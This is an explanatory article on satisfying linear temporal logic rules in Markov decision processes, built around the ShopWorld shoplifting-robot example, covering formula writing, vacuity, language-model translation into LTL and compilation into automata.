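# Planning under temporal logic rules: satisfying linear temporal logic specifications in Markov decision processes while maximising reward

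## The planning problem and the shopping robot

Planning under temporal logic rules is a branch of automated planning in which a designer states some of an agent's instructions as logical formulas about how events unfold over time. A typical instruction is "never leave the store holding something you have not bought". The agent usually also has goals, and often a numerical reward to collect, so a planning algorithm searches for a way of acting that keeps the rules while doing well on the goals and reward. The formulas are written in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds a few operators for time to ordinary true-or-false logic. A Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical model of choice under uncertainty, represents the agent's surroundings.

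Amir Pnueli brought temporal logic into computer science in 1977 as a way to state what a running program must and must not do. Probabilistic model checking later extended the idea to systems that involve chance, by computing the probability that a modelled system satisfies a formula. Where the model leaves some choices open, the same computation also finds the choices that maximise this probability, and these form a plan. From about 2011, robotics researchers including Ding, Smith, Belta and Rus used this to control robots in uncertain environments. A group at Tufts University then applied it to social and moral norms. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) argued in *Value Alignment or Misalignment* that machines should represent their norms as explicit formulas, and Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) worked out in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* what an agent should do when its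 norms conflict.

### States, labels and policies

At each step of an MDP, the world is in one of finitely many states, the agent chooses an action, and the world moves at random to the next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. This is the Markov property, and most of the dispute about rules and rewards depends on it. To use an MDP with logic, its states also need labels. A proposition is a yes-or-no fact, such as whether a robot is holding something, and the label of a state is the set of propositions true in it.

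A labelled MDP is a tuple $M = \langle S, A, P, s_0, \gamma, L \rangle$. Here $S$ and $A$ are the sets of states and actions, $P(s,a,s')$ is the probability of arriving in $s'$ after taking action $a$ in $s$, and $s_0$ is the agent's starting state. The function $L$ maps each state to its label, a subset of the set $\Pi$ of all propositions. The discount factor $\gamma$, with $0 \le \gamma < 1$, matters only when there is a reward.

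A run of the agent produces a trajectory $\tau = s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots$ A reward function $R(s,a,s')$ attaches a number to each step of it, and the return of the trajectory is the discounted sum

$$G(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

Discounting makes later rewards count for less and keeps their sum finite. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 60 for the agent's third action adds $0.9^2 \times 60 = 48.6$ to the return.

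A policy $\pi$ maps the history so far to a probability distribution over the agent's actions. A stationary policy depends only on the current state. If the only aim is to maximise expected return, which is the average of $G$ over the random trajectories that result from following $\pi$, then some stationary policy is always optimal. Rules about the past can require a policy that also depends on earlier parts of the history.

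### A shop with one item

ShopWorld is a toy MDP that the Tufts group has used since 2017. A robot stands in a shop that sells one object. It has four actions, pickUp, putDown, buy and leaveStore, and the episode ends when it leaves. In the version of Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz (2020), in *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions*, five propositions describe the situation:

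- *holding*: the robot has the object in hand
- *bought*: it has paid for the object at some earlier step
- *canAfford*: its money covers the price
- *onShelf*: the object is on the shelf
- *leftStore*: the robot is outside

For a given starting sum, there are at most eight states (shelf or hand, paid or unpaid, inside or outside) if an object that the robot puts down goes back on the shelf.

The figures come from the 2017 paper. The robot has 50 dollars, the shop sells a trinket for 30 dollars, and leaving with the trinket earns a reward of 60. Each step in the shop reduces the reward by 0.1. A robot that takes the trinket without paying still receives the 60, but the shop catches it with a small probability $p$, and the penalty is 100. Ignoring the 0.1 and the discount, buying yields $60 - 30 = 30$ and stealing yields $60 - 100p$ on average. A robot that maximises this reward therefore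 steals whenever $p$ is below 0.3. If it has only 20 dollars, it cannot buy the trinket, and stealing is better than leaving with nothing whenever $p$ is below 0.6. At $p = 0.1$, the value used from here on, stealing yields 50 on average.

The 2020 version has no such reward. The robot's goal is to leave with the object, but a rule against shoplifting takes priority. If the robot has enough money, it performs pickUp, buy, leaveStore. Otherwise, it leaves without the object.

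### What the operators mean

An LTL formula is true or false of a sequence of labels. The honest trip, with 50 dollars at the start, gives this one:

- step 0: {*onShelf*, *canAfford*}
- step 1, after pickUp: {*holding*, *canAfford*}
- step 2, after buy: {*holding*, *bought*}
- step 3, after leaveStore: {*holding*, *bought*, *leftStore*}

*canAfford* drops out at step 2 because the remaining 20 dollars no longer cover the price. Standard LTL works on infinite sequences, so let the last label repeat for ever. (There is also a variant of the logic for finite sequences, which suits episodes that end; *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces* (2017) builds on an extension of it.)

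| Formula | Meaning | Evaluated at step 0 |
|---|---|---|
| X *holding* | *holding* is true at the next step | True, because of step 1 |
| F *leftStore* | *leftStore* is true now or at some later step | True, because of step 3 |
| G *holding* | *holding* is true now and at every later step | False, because of step 0 |
| *canAfford* U *bought* | *bought* becomes true at some step, and *canAfford* is true at every step before it | True: *canAfford* at steps 0 and 1, *bought* at step 2 |
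| *canAfford* W *bought* | The same, except that *bought* may never come, provided *canAfford* then stays true for ever | True, for the same reason |

The last two operators, "until" and "weak until", differ when the awaited event never happens. At step 1, for example, *holding* U *onShelf* is false because the trinket never returns to the shelf, but *holding* W *onShelf* is true because the robot holds the trinket from then on. In general, $\varphi$ W $\psi$ is shorthand for ($\varphi$ U $\psi$) or G $\varphi$. Operators can also be nested. For example, X G *holding* is true at step 0 even though G *holding* is false there. A trajectory $\tau$ satisfies a formula $\varphi$, written $\tau \models \varphi$, when the formula is true at step 0.

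### What counts as the best policy

The general problem consists of an MDP $M$, LTL formulas $\varphi_1, \dots, \varphi_n$ (the specifications) and a reward $R$. The task is to find the best policy, but "best" has several defensible meanings. The example of the robot with 20 dollars shows how much they differ, because the robot can get the trinket or stay honest but not both.

If the rule against shoplifting is a hard constraint, the planner maximises expected return over only those policies with $\Pr_\pi(\tau \models \varphi) = 1$, and the robot leaves the shop with nothing. In some environments, however, bad luck can cause a violation whatever the agent does, so no policy meets the constraint. Arnold and colleagues suggest instead maximising reward over the behaviour that satisfies the norms as far as possible.

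A designer might instead accept a small risk and require only $\Pr_\pi(\tau \models \varphi) \geq 0.95$. Policies may randomise, so the reward-maximising robot steals on one trip in twenty, for an expected return of $0.05 \times 50 = 2.5$. The designer presumably meant the allowance for accidents, but a bound on probability does not distinguish accidents from deliberate theft, and any policy that leaves some of the allowance unused earns less.

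Suppose the designer instead asks the robot to maximise the probability of satisfying both the goal and the rule. For the poor robot that probability is zero under every policy, so stealing is as good as any other policy. Kasenberg and Scheutz make this point about conflicting norms in general, and it is the reason for assigning each specification a level of importance. With priorities, the rule ranks above the goal, so the robot leaves with nothing. With weights, the robot steals if the goal has the greater weight, doesn't steal if the rule does, and is indifferent if the weights are equal.

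### Why write a rule at all

A designer could skip the logic and fine the robot for theft instead. This works well in ShopWorld because the state records both *holding* and *bought*, so the fine can apply whenever the robot leaves with an unpaid trinket, whether or not the shop notices. Any fine above 30 makes the richer robot buy, and any fine above 60 makes the poorer one leave with nothing.

Arnold and colleagues' case against rewards therefore rests on other examples. They criticised inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches people act and infers a reward function that would explain their behaviour. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, later reduced the objections to three: rewards on single states and steps cannot capture rules that depend on history, people find them hard to interpret, and they transfer poorly to new environments.

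The 2017 paper illustrates the objection about history with a three-state world. Action $a_0$ leads to $s_1$ from both $s_0$ and $s_2$. At $s_1$ the agent can take $a_1$ to $s_2$ or $a_2$ back to $s_0$. Two norms require, in effect, that an agent that has come from $s_0$ go on to $s_2$, and that an agent that has come from $s_2$ not return there. An obedient agent therefore alternates between $a_1$ and $a_2$ at $s_1$. But for any Markovian reward (one that depends only on the latest step), some stationary, deterministic policy is optimal, and such a policy takes the same action at $s_1$ every time.

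Arnold and colleagues put the failure rate of these policies at 50 per cent, which seems too low. That figure is right for an agent that chooses between $a_1$ and $a_2$ with equal probability at $s_1$. But an agent that always takes $a_2$ breaks the first norm in every round, and one that always takes $a_1$ breaks the second in every round after the first.

A Markovian reward can make the alternating policy optimal only if it also makes policies that never alternate optimal. A constant reward does this trivially, since it makes every policy optimal. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) explains that the problem is general because any policy that mixes the actions of optimal policies is itself optimal. By the same reasoning, no Markovian reward expresses the task "always go in the same direction". In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved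 a broader result for three types of task: a set of acceptable behaviours, a ranking of behaviours and a ranking of trajectories. Each type includes tasks that no Markovian reward captures.

The other two objections, as Kasenberg (2017) explains them in *AI Ethics*, are less technical. A learned reward function is ultimately a relation between numbers, which someone worried about a robot would have to interpret. The function also refers to the particular states of the world in which the robot learned it, and a new environment has different states even when the same moral principle applies.

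### The reply, and what survives it

The standard reply to the objection about history is to put the history into the state. Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2011) describe how to do this in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, and credit the construction to Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996). It starts with a reward that depends on the whole sequence of states so far, and builds a larger MDP whose states carry just enough extra information for the reward to depend only on the current state. Rewarding a goal only the first time it comes true takes one extra bit, which records whether it has been true before; in their smallest example, a process with two states becomes one with four. Each policy for the larger MDP corresponds to a history-dependent policy for the original with the same value, so solving the larger MDP also solves the original problem.

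The same method works for the three-state world. We can split $s_1$ into two copies, one for arrivals from $s_0$ and one for arrivals from $s_2$, and give a reward of 1 for $a_1$ in the first copy and for $a_2$ in the second. An ordinary planner will then alternate between the two actions. ShopWorld already uses this method, since its designers chose to store *bought*, a fact about the past, in the state.

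Arnold and colleagues anticipated this proposal, which they call "moral splitting", and answer that the extra information has to come from outside the learning method. Kasenberg gives the example of rent. Whether you owe it depends on whether you have already paid this month, but a machine that only observes tenants cannot determine in advance that this is the information to store. If it stored everything, it would never encounter the same state twice and could not generalise. This is a strong argument about learning from observation, but it fails when a designer already knows the rule, at least for rules that a finite memory can track.

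The designer still has to work out what the memory should hold. Thiébaux and colleagues note that building the enlarged MDP by hand can be very difficult, and that its size affects how well many solution methods perform. In the methods they survey, the designer therefore writes the rewarded behaviour as a temporal logic formula, and a program derives the larger state space from it. Reward machines, which are finite-state machines that give rewards based on what has happened so far, offer a similar approach. *Skill Machines* (2022) describes how to convert tasks in several fragments of LTL into reward machines that give a reward of 1 on completion and 0 otherwise. In practice, then, the reply tends to bring the formula back as the source of the reward.

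LTL and reward machines still differ in expressive power. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) ranks reward machines below LTL because they cannot express conditions on an infinite sequence, such as returning to a charger again and again for ever. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of stating an objective and found that LTL and reward machines each express tasks that the other cannot. The two claims use different criteria. Subramani and colleagues test whether one formalism can reproduce every ranking of stationary policies that the other can produce, in every finite environment. Two objectives can fail this test and still agree on the best policy. The result does show a weakness of LTL, which is that a formula gives each trajectory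 only a 1 or a 0. On its own, a formula therefore ranks policies by probability of success and cannot distinguish a successful trip that earned 30 dollars from one that earned 10, which is a good reason to use a reward alongside the rules.

The complaints about interpretation and transfer apply to tables of numbers and learned functions, but much less to reward machines, which, like formulas, are defined over propositions. A formula is still shorter, and it states what should happen, whereas a reward machine specifies how to reward it. Either can be reused in a new shop only if that shop has the same propositions.

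A rule differs most clearly from a fine when the price of the goods changes. If the robot can't afford to buy what it is sent for, a fine of 61 dollars will deter it from stealing a trinket worth 60 dollars but not a watch worth 500. A rule that outranks the reward works unchanged whatever the goods are worth. A designer can imitate such a rule with a fine larger than anything the robot could gain, but that requires a known limit on the gains, and Kasenberg and colleagues point out that a designer may not know in advance how many objects the shop contains.

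## Writing the rule as a formula

To build an honest shopping robot, a designer might start from the sentence "do not shoplift". None of ShopWorld's five propositions means shoplifting, so the designer has to define it with the ones available: the robot is outside, it has the object in hand, and it has not paid. Kasenberg and colleagues write the prohibition as

G ¬(*leftStore* ∧ *holding* ∧ ¬*bought*)

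and the errand of bringing the object home as

F (*leftStore* ∧ *holding*).

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". In the prohibition, the expression in brackets describes shoplifting at a single step, ¬ negates it, and G applies the negation to every step. The errand needs only one step at which the robot is outside and holding the object.

Small changes to these formulas can greatly change their meaning. The formula ¬G (*leftStore* ∧ *holding* ∧ ¬*bought*) means only that there is some step at which the robot is not shoplifting, which is true of any thief who starts inside the shop. F *leftStore* ∧ F *holding* is true of a robot that picks up the trinket, puts it back and walks out, because the two events may happen at different steps. G (*holding* → *bought*), where → means "if … then", is false as soon as the robot picks up an unpaid trinket. In the shop that *Generating Justifications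 for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) describes, the robot can buy only what it has already picked up, so it could never buy anything without breaking this rule. A correct version with an arrow is G ((*leftStore* ∧ *holding*) → *bought*), which is equivalent to the original prohibition.

### Testing the formulas on four trajectories

A simple test is to write down a few trajectories and work out the truth value of each formula by hand.

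| What the robot does | What is true at the end | Prohibition | Errand |
|---|---|---|---|
| pickUp, buy, leaveStore | *leftStore*, *holding*, *bought* | True | True |
| leaveStore | *leftStore* | True | False |
| pickUp, leaveStore | *leftStore*, *holding* | False | True |
| Stays in the shop for ever without buying | *leftStore* never becomes true | True | False |

The prohibition has the intended truth value in all four cases, but theft satisfies the errand formula. Kasenberg and colleagues rely on priorities to stop the robot from completing its errand this way. A designer could instead write the errand as F (*leftStore* ∧ *holding* ∧ *bought*). Theft would then satisfy neither formula, and the robot with 20 dollars would gain nothing by stealing, whatever the weights. But the designer would have to include every further rule about how to get the object in every errand formula, whereas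 a separate prohibition applies to all errands.

The table also shows that a robot can keep the prohibition by doing nothing. *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with a robot that answers questions about its rules. The user asks it to suppose that it did not have to leave the store holding everything, and it answers that it would have left the store and broken no rules. Only the errand gives the robot a reason to buy anything.

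Other loopholes come from what the propositions leave out. ShopWorld has only four actions, but a robot in a real shop could hand the trinket to an accomplice or throw it out of the door, and then leave with empty hands. The prohibition would be true because *holding* is false at every step outside. If the robot later picks the trinket up from the pavement, the prohibition becomes false after all, since *leftStore* is still true and G covers the later steps. The 2019 version of the rule would miss this. It has *leave* in place of *leftStore*, and *leave* is true only at the step at which the robot walks out. (The difference never shows in ShopWorld, where the episode ends at the door.)

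The designer could write the rule about the object instead, as G ¬(*objectOutside* ∧ ¬*bought*). This covers both the accomplice and the throw, but the robot also breaks the rule when another customer steals the trinket. Avoiding that requires another proposition about who moved the object. The original rule can also be too strict. If the robot's owner has paid for the trinket in advance, *bought* is false because the robot itself has not paid, so collecting the trinket counts as shoplifting.

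### Vacuous satisfaction

A system can satisfy some rules by doing nothing, which engineers who verify hardware and software call satisfying them vacuously. For example, a typical requirement is G (*request* → F *grant*), meaning that a grant eventually follows every request, and it is true of a system in which no request ever arrives. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) restates an early definition by Beer and colleagues, under which a formula is vacuous in one of its parts if replacing that part with any other formula never changes whether the system satisfies the whole. Beer and colleagues also described how to generate an "interesting witness", a run that satisfies the formula in a non-trivial way. Kupferman and Vardi explain in *Vacuity Detection in Temporal Model Checking* that this matters because most model-checking tools give no such witness when a check succeeds,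 although the system or the specification may still contain an error.

We can apply the definition to the prohibition by replacing each proposition in turn with "true" or "false", whichever makes the formula harder to satisfy. If the system still satisfies this stronger formula, the proposition has no effect.

| Replacement | Stronger formula | Honest trip with 50 dollars | Empty-handed trip with 20 dollars |
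|---|---|---|---|
| *bought* becomes "false" | G ¬(*leftStore* ∧ *holding*) | False | True |
| *holding* becomes "true" | G ¬(*leftStore* ∧ ¬*bought*) | True | False |
| *leftStore* becomes "true" | G ¬(*holding* ∧ ¬*bought*) | False | True |

The honest trip on its own satisfies the prohibition vacuously. The robot would also have kept a rule against ever leaving without a purchase, so *holding* has no effect. But each of the stronger formulas is false on at least one of the two trips, so all three propositions matter for a robot that may start with either sum. The test is informative only if it covers the range of situations the robot may face. Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues make the general point in *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* with the formula "p or q". If a system with only one possible course of events satisfies this formula, it does so vacuously, because whichever half is true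 makes the other irrelevant.

Vacuity is sometimes acceptable. The robot with 20 dollars should leave empty-handed, and *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, cites studies in which the people checking a system did not regard every vacuity as a problem. The test can also miss real faults. On the thief's trip, replacing either of the errand's propositions with "false" makes the errand false, so both have an effect. The errand's fault is a missing proposition, and vacuity tests detect only superfluous ones.

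Fisman and colleagues also developed a test that needs no system, which suits planning because a program constructs the behaviour from the formula. They mention the criticism that such automatic construction merely shifts the difficulty to writing a correct specification. Their test replaces part of the formula with a fresh proposition and checks whether any trajectory satisfies the original but not the altered version. If none does, the part is superfluous in every system, and the formula is "inherently vacuous". For example, suppose a cautious designer adds G ¬(*leftStore* ∧ *holding*) to the prohibition. The new rule forbids taking even paid goods outside, so the proposition *bought* has no effect and the errand becomes impossible. An LTL satisfiability checker can run the test, and the memory needed in the worst case is polynomial in the length of the formula, as it is for satisfiability.

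Maoz and Shalom (2020) found in *Inherent Vacuity for GR(1) Specifications* that such faults are common in benchmark specifications written in GR(1), a fragment of LTL. Removing the superfluous parts sometimes made automatic construction considerably faster. The algorithm in *Synthesizing Non-Vacuous Systems* (2017) instead requires the constructed system to have at least one interesting witness for each strengthened version of the formula. A shopping robot that always left empty-handed would fail, because it must carry a purchase out of the shop on at least one possible trajectory.

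### Where the memory sits

The prohibition is so short because the state already records *bought*. Suppose instead that the state records only events. Let *pay* be true only at the step at which the robot pays, and *exitWithItem* only at the step at which it carries an item out. G ¬(*exitWithItem* ∧ ¬*pay*) would now be wrong, since an honest robot pays before it leaves and *pay* is false again by the time it reaches the door. The formula itself has to connect the two steps:

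(¬*exitWithItem*) W *pay*.

This means the robot does not carry an item out before paying. With U in place of W, payment would be compulsory, so the robot with 20 dollars could not comply even by leaving empty-handed. The W rule has the same truth values as the prohibition on the four trajectories. The planner still has to keep track of whether the robot has paid, but the automaton it builds from the formula now stores this information.

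The two versions can differ after the first payment. Once *pay* has been true, nothing that happens later can make the W rule false. The robot could buy a trinket and also leave with a watch without paying for it, either then or the next day. Using one rule per item, such as (¬*exitWith*(*watch*)) W *pay*(*watch*), fixes this. The G version also needs a separate *bought* for each item, because a single *bought* for the whole shop would still allow the robot to take the watch after buying the trinket.

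Refunds cause a further problem. If the robot returns the watch for a refund and later takes it without paying, the W rule for the watch is still true because of the old payment. With *bought* in the state, the model of the shop can set it back to false at the refund, and the G rule then covers the theft. The designer of the W rule would have to add a formula that starts it afresh:

G (*refund*(*watch*) → X ((¬*exitWith*(*watch*)) W *pay*(*watch*))).

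### Rules about every object

Writing a separate formula for each item is tedious, so Kasenberg and colleagues extended LTL to what they call violation enumeration language (VEL), in which propositions can refer to objects, as in *holding*(*x*). Their example shop sells a pair of glasses and a watch. A designer can use the variable *x* in three ways:

- ∀*x*, "for every object", joins the copies of the formula for the individual objects with "and".
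- ∃*x*, "for some object", joins them with "or".
- ⟨*x*⟩ makes each copy a specification of its own, with the same weight and priority as the others. The 2019 work calls such a variable "costly", because the violation cost is the number of objects for which the formula is false. With several costly variables, it is the number of combinations.

The errand F (*leftStore* ∧ *holding*(*x*)) then has these violation costs:

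| The robot leaves with | ∀*x* | ∃*x* | ⟨*x*⟩ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses and watch | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Glasses only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Kasenberg and colleagues use ⟨*x*⟩ for both the errand and the prohibition. A robot that steals both items therefore has a violation cost of 2, whereas ∀*x* would give 1. The difference can change which plan is best when rules conflict. Using ∃*x* for the prohibition would be a mistake, because ∃*x* G ¬(*leftStore* ∧ *holding*(*x*) ∧ ¬*bought*(*x*)) means that there is some object the robot does not steal. The robot could then steal the watch as long as it did not steal the glasses.

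The position of the quantifier can matter too. If the robot can make several trips, ∀*x* F (*leftStore* ∧ *holding*(*x*)) allows it to fetch the items one at a time, whereas F ∀*x* (*leftStore* ∧ *holding*(*x*)) requires it to be outside with all of them at once. "Bring everything home" could mean either. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) deals with this kind of ambiguity in ATL, a related logic about what groups of agents can achieve. Some requirements in its test set have several readings, and a translation counts as an exact match only if it includes them all.

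### Translation by language models

Most people who might want to give a robot a rule can't write LTL, so researchers have tried using language models to translate for them. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) reports near-perfect scores on older test sets, but notes that these sets leave out grounding, the step of matching phrases such as "has paid" to the propositions of a particular environment.

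Accuracy is lower on harder tests. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) generated 897 distinct formulas at random and added 578 logically equivalent rewritings. They produced four English versions of each of the 1,475 formulas, one from fixed templates and three from language models that paraphrased it. They counted a translation as correct if the program Spot found it logically equivalent to the original formula. Without worked examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 translated 67.69 per cent of the sentences correctly and GPT-5.5 62.78 per cent. Accuracy fell as the formulas grew larger and their temporal operators were more deeply nested, while the length of the English sentence mattered much less. These figures still exclude grounding, since the sentences contained placeholders such as "prop_1". When the sentences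 described a robot moving between coloured regions, Opus 4.7 translated only 48.37 per cent correctly.

Random formulas are probably harder to translate than a rule like the prohibition, which has only eight symbols and one temporal operator. Requirements from real software documents may be a better guide. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, took 15 of these, had six models translate each five times, and judged the 450 formulas by hand. The models' scores ranged from 63 per cent correct for GPT 5-mini to 83 per cent for GPT 5.2, but with only 15 requirements, a single difficult one can shift a score by several points. GPT-4o, an older model, did worse on a larger set. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) reports that it produced correct formulas for 49 of 112 aerospace requirements and often missed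 time constraints that the text only implied.

Few of the errors that Newcomb and Ochoa counted would stop a planner from running. They found only two syntax errors, compared with 32 omissions of part of the requirement, 29 badly formulated propositions and 23 formulas that could be true when someone had violated the requirement. Small models do make syntax errors, but fixing them is not enough. In *LTLGuard* (2026), a set of aids raised Mistral-7B's share of well-formed formulas from 10.0 to 92.8 per cent, yet only 38.5 per cent had the right meaning.

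The requirement with the lowest success rate in Newcomb and Ochoa's set, about one correct translation in six, allowed a manual override except under two conditions. A typical wrong answer allowed the override if neither condition holds but left open what happens if one does. In many formulas, the models reversed the "if … then". The same mistake in the prohibition would give G (*bought* → (*leftStore* ∧ *holding*)), which resembles the correct version. Two of the four test trajectories are enough to expose the mistake, because the formula is true of the thief, who never buys anything, and false of the honest robot, which has already paid while it is still in the shop.

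### Checking a translation

A user who can't read LTL can check an English version of the formula. In the system of Bayat and colleagues, a program with fixed templates turns the formula back into English, and the user confirms the result before planning begins. A language model adds an explanation, but the confirmation is based only on the template version. The team's benchmark suggests why this is wise. After reviewing the paraphrases that no model had translated correctly, the team rewrote 29.3 per cent of all the paraphrases.

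Template English tends to be clumsy. Kasenberg and colleagues wrote a program that renders the prohibition as "I must not leave the store while holding anything which I have not bought". In their study, 89 participants found dialogues in this style more intelligible than dialogues with a more literal rendering ("always not leave the store and holding thing and not bought thing"). But the participants rated their own understanding, and the study did not test whether they would notice a wrong formula. The smoother version also loses a distinction, because the program treats ⟨*x*⟩ as ∀*x*. "I must leave the store while holding everything" sounds all or nothing, but each missing item counts separately in the robot's errand. The program handles only formulas that apply one G or F to a list of facts joined by "and". It cannot render the W rule, which is a practical reason to keep *bought* in the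 state.

Newcomb and Ochoa recommend ltl2timeline, a tool that draws a formula as a timeline. They also considered generating several translations and choosing the best, but this requires someone who can judge between them. Checking whether the translations are worded the same way does not work well either. GPT 5.2 was the most accurate model on the first attempt but the least consistent, partly because it wrote equivalent formulas in different ways.

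An equivalence checker such as Spot avoids that problem. If two translations are not equivalent, some trajectory makes one true and the other false, and the user can judge that trajectory without knowing any logic. For instance, to choose between the W rule for the whole shop and the W rule for each item, the user only has to say whether the robot may pay for only the glasses and leave with the watch too.

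## Compiling the formula into a finite-state automaton

A planner chooses actions one at a time, but an LTL formula is true or false of a whole trajectory. A program therefore converts the formula into an automaton, a finite-state machine that reads the label of each state the agent reaches and updates its own state in response. The automaton's current state records everything about the past that can still affect whether the formula is true. For the rule against shoplifting, it needs only one bit, which records whether the robot has already shoplifted. Other formulas need more memory, and some need a different kind of automaton because no finite part of a trajectory is enough to determine whether they are true.

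### Good and bad prefixes

*Model Checking of Safety Properties* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2010; first published 2001) gives the standard definitions. A finite sequence of labels is a bad prefix for a formula if the formula is false however the sequence continues, and a good prefix if the formula is true however it continues. A formula is safe if every trajectory that violates it begins with a bad prefix, and co-safe if every trajectory that satisfies it begins with a good prefix. A formula is therefore co-safe exactly when its negation is safe.

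A robot that has 50 dollars and steals the object produces the label sequence {*onShelf*, *canAfford*}, {*holding*, *canAfford*}, {*holding*, *canAfford*, *leftStore*}. This sequence is a bad prefix for the prohibition, since nothing the robot does later can undo the theft. It is also a good prefix for the errand, which only requires the robot to be outside with the object at some step. The prohibition is safe and the errand is co-safe. The ShopWorld paper by Kasenberg and colleagues swaps the two definitions in its prose but classifies both formulas correctly, so the slip does not affect the planner.

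The definitions also distinguish "until" (U) from "weak until" (W). The formula (¬*exitWithItem*) W *pay* is safe because a robot can violate it only by carrying something out before paying, which can be detected as soon as it happens. With U in place of W, never paying is also a violation, but no finite part of the trajectory proves it, because the robot might still pay later. The U formula is co-safe, since every trajectory that satisfies it includes a payment.

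Many formulas belong to neither class. Suppose a designer joins the prohibition and the errand with "and". A robot that stays in the shop forever violates the combined formula, but its run has no bad prefix. A robot that completes the errand without stealing satisfies the formula, but there is no good prefix because the formula alone does not rule out a later theft. This is a practical reason to keep the two as separate specifications.

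Deciding whether an arbitrary formula is safe is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with memory polynomial in the length of the input. Kupferman and Vardi also restate a quick test by Sistla that is sufficient but not necessary. Once every "not" has been pushed inwards until it applies only to single propositions, the formula is safe if its only temporal operators are X, G and W, and co-safe if they are X, F and U. The refund rule from the previous section uses only G, X and W, so it passes the test for safety.

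### Formula progression

One way to build the automaton is formula progression, which Bacchus and Kabanza (2000) developed to control a planner's search. The procedure reads one label and rewrites the formula into what must hold from the next step on, which I will call the remainder.

 The rules are these:

| Formula | Remainder after reading a label |
|---|---|
| No temporal operator | TRUE if the label satisfies the formula, otherwise FALSE |
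| X φ | φ |
| G φ | (remainder of φ) ∧ G φ |
| F φ | (remainder of φ) ∨ F φ |
| φ U ψ | (remainder of ψ) ∨ ((remainder of φ) ∧ (φ U ψ)) |

For formulas joined by "and" (∧) or "or" (∨), the procedure rewrites each part separately. The rule for W has the same form as the rule for U. The procedure also simplifies as it goes, replacing TRUE ∧ φ with φ and FALSE ∧ φ with FALSE. Bacchus and Kabanza proved that a formula is true at one step exactly when its remainder is true at the next.

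Their planner builds plans forwards from the initial state and computes remainders as it goes. When a remainder becomes FALSE, it discards the partial plan and all its continuations. One of their rules, for a robot that stacks blocks, forbids dismantling a tower that is already consistent with the goal.

To compile a formula in advance, a program computes the remainder for every possible label, makes each new remainder a state, and repeats this from the new states until no more appear. This always ends if the program treats equivalent remainders as the same state, because each remainder combines parts of the original formula, and finitely many parts allow only finitely many combinations that differ in meaning. Otherwise, the process may never end. For example, two labels without *p* turn G F *p* into F *p* ∧ F *p* ∧ G F *p*, and each further such label adds another F *p*.

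### Three automata for the shop

The prohibition G ¬(*leftStore* ∧ *holding* ∧ ¬*bought*) contains three propositions, so the automaton has 2³ = 8 possible input letters, one for each set of these propositions that may be true at a step. The letter {*holding*} makes the bracketed expression false, so its negation becomes TRUE and the remainder simplifies to the original formula. Six other letters have the same effect. Only {*leftStore*, *holding*} makes the bracketed expression true, and the remainder is then FALSE. Since FALSE never changes, the automaton has two states, the original formula and FALSE.

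| Current state | After {*leftStore*, *holding*} | After any of the other seven letters |
|---|---|---|
| In force: the original formula | Violated | In force |
| Violated: FALSE | Violated | Violated |

The errand F (*leftStore* ∧ *holding*) mentions only two propositions, which gives four letters.

| Current state | After {*leftStore*, *holding*} | After any of the other three letters |
|---|---|---|
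| Pending: the original formula | Done | Pending |
| Done: TRUE | Done | Done |

The rule (¬*exitWithItem*) W *pay* can become permanently satisfied or permanently violated, so its automaton has three states, one for each outcome and one for while the rule is still undecided. In this table, ∅ is the letter in which neither proposition is true.

| Current state | ∅ | {*pay*} | {*exitWithItem*} | {*exitWithItem*, *pay*} |
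|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid: the original formula | Unpaid | Paid | Violated | Paid |
| Paid: TRUE | Paid | Paid | Paid | Paid |
| Violated: FALSE | Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

The letter in the last column never occurs in a shop where the robot does one thing at a time, but the automaton's transition table must have an entry for every letter.

Replacing W with U leaves this transition table unchanged, so the automaton also needs a set of accepting states to distinguish the two rules. In the system of Kasenberg and colleagues, the automaton for a co-safe formula accepts good prefixes, and the automaton for a safe formula accepts bad ones. The accepting state is therefore Violated for the W rule and Paid for the U rule.

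Adding the refund rule for the watch to the W rule for the watch still gives only three states, but Paid is no longer permanent:

| Current state | Nothing happens | Payment | Refund | Exit with the watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid | Unpaid | Paid | Unpaid | Violated |
| Paid | Paid | Paid | Unpaid | Paid |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

### When progression notices a violation late

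Rewriting does not always reveal a violation at once. Kupferman and Vardi give the example G (*p* ∨ (X *q* ∧ X ¬*q*)). Since *q* cannot be both true and false at the next step, this formula is equivalent to G *p*, so a single label without *p* is a bad prefix. Progression, however, produces a remainder that contains *q* ∧ ¬*q*, and the four simplification rules listed by Bacchus and Kabanza do not reduce it to FALSE. The remainder becomes FALSE only when the program reads another label, so the violation is not recorded if the episode ends first.

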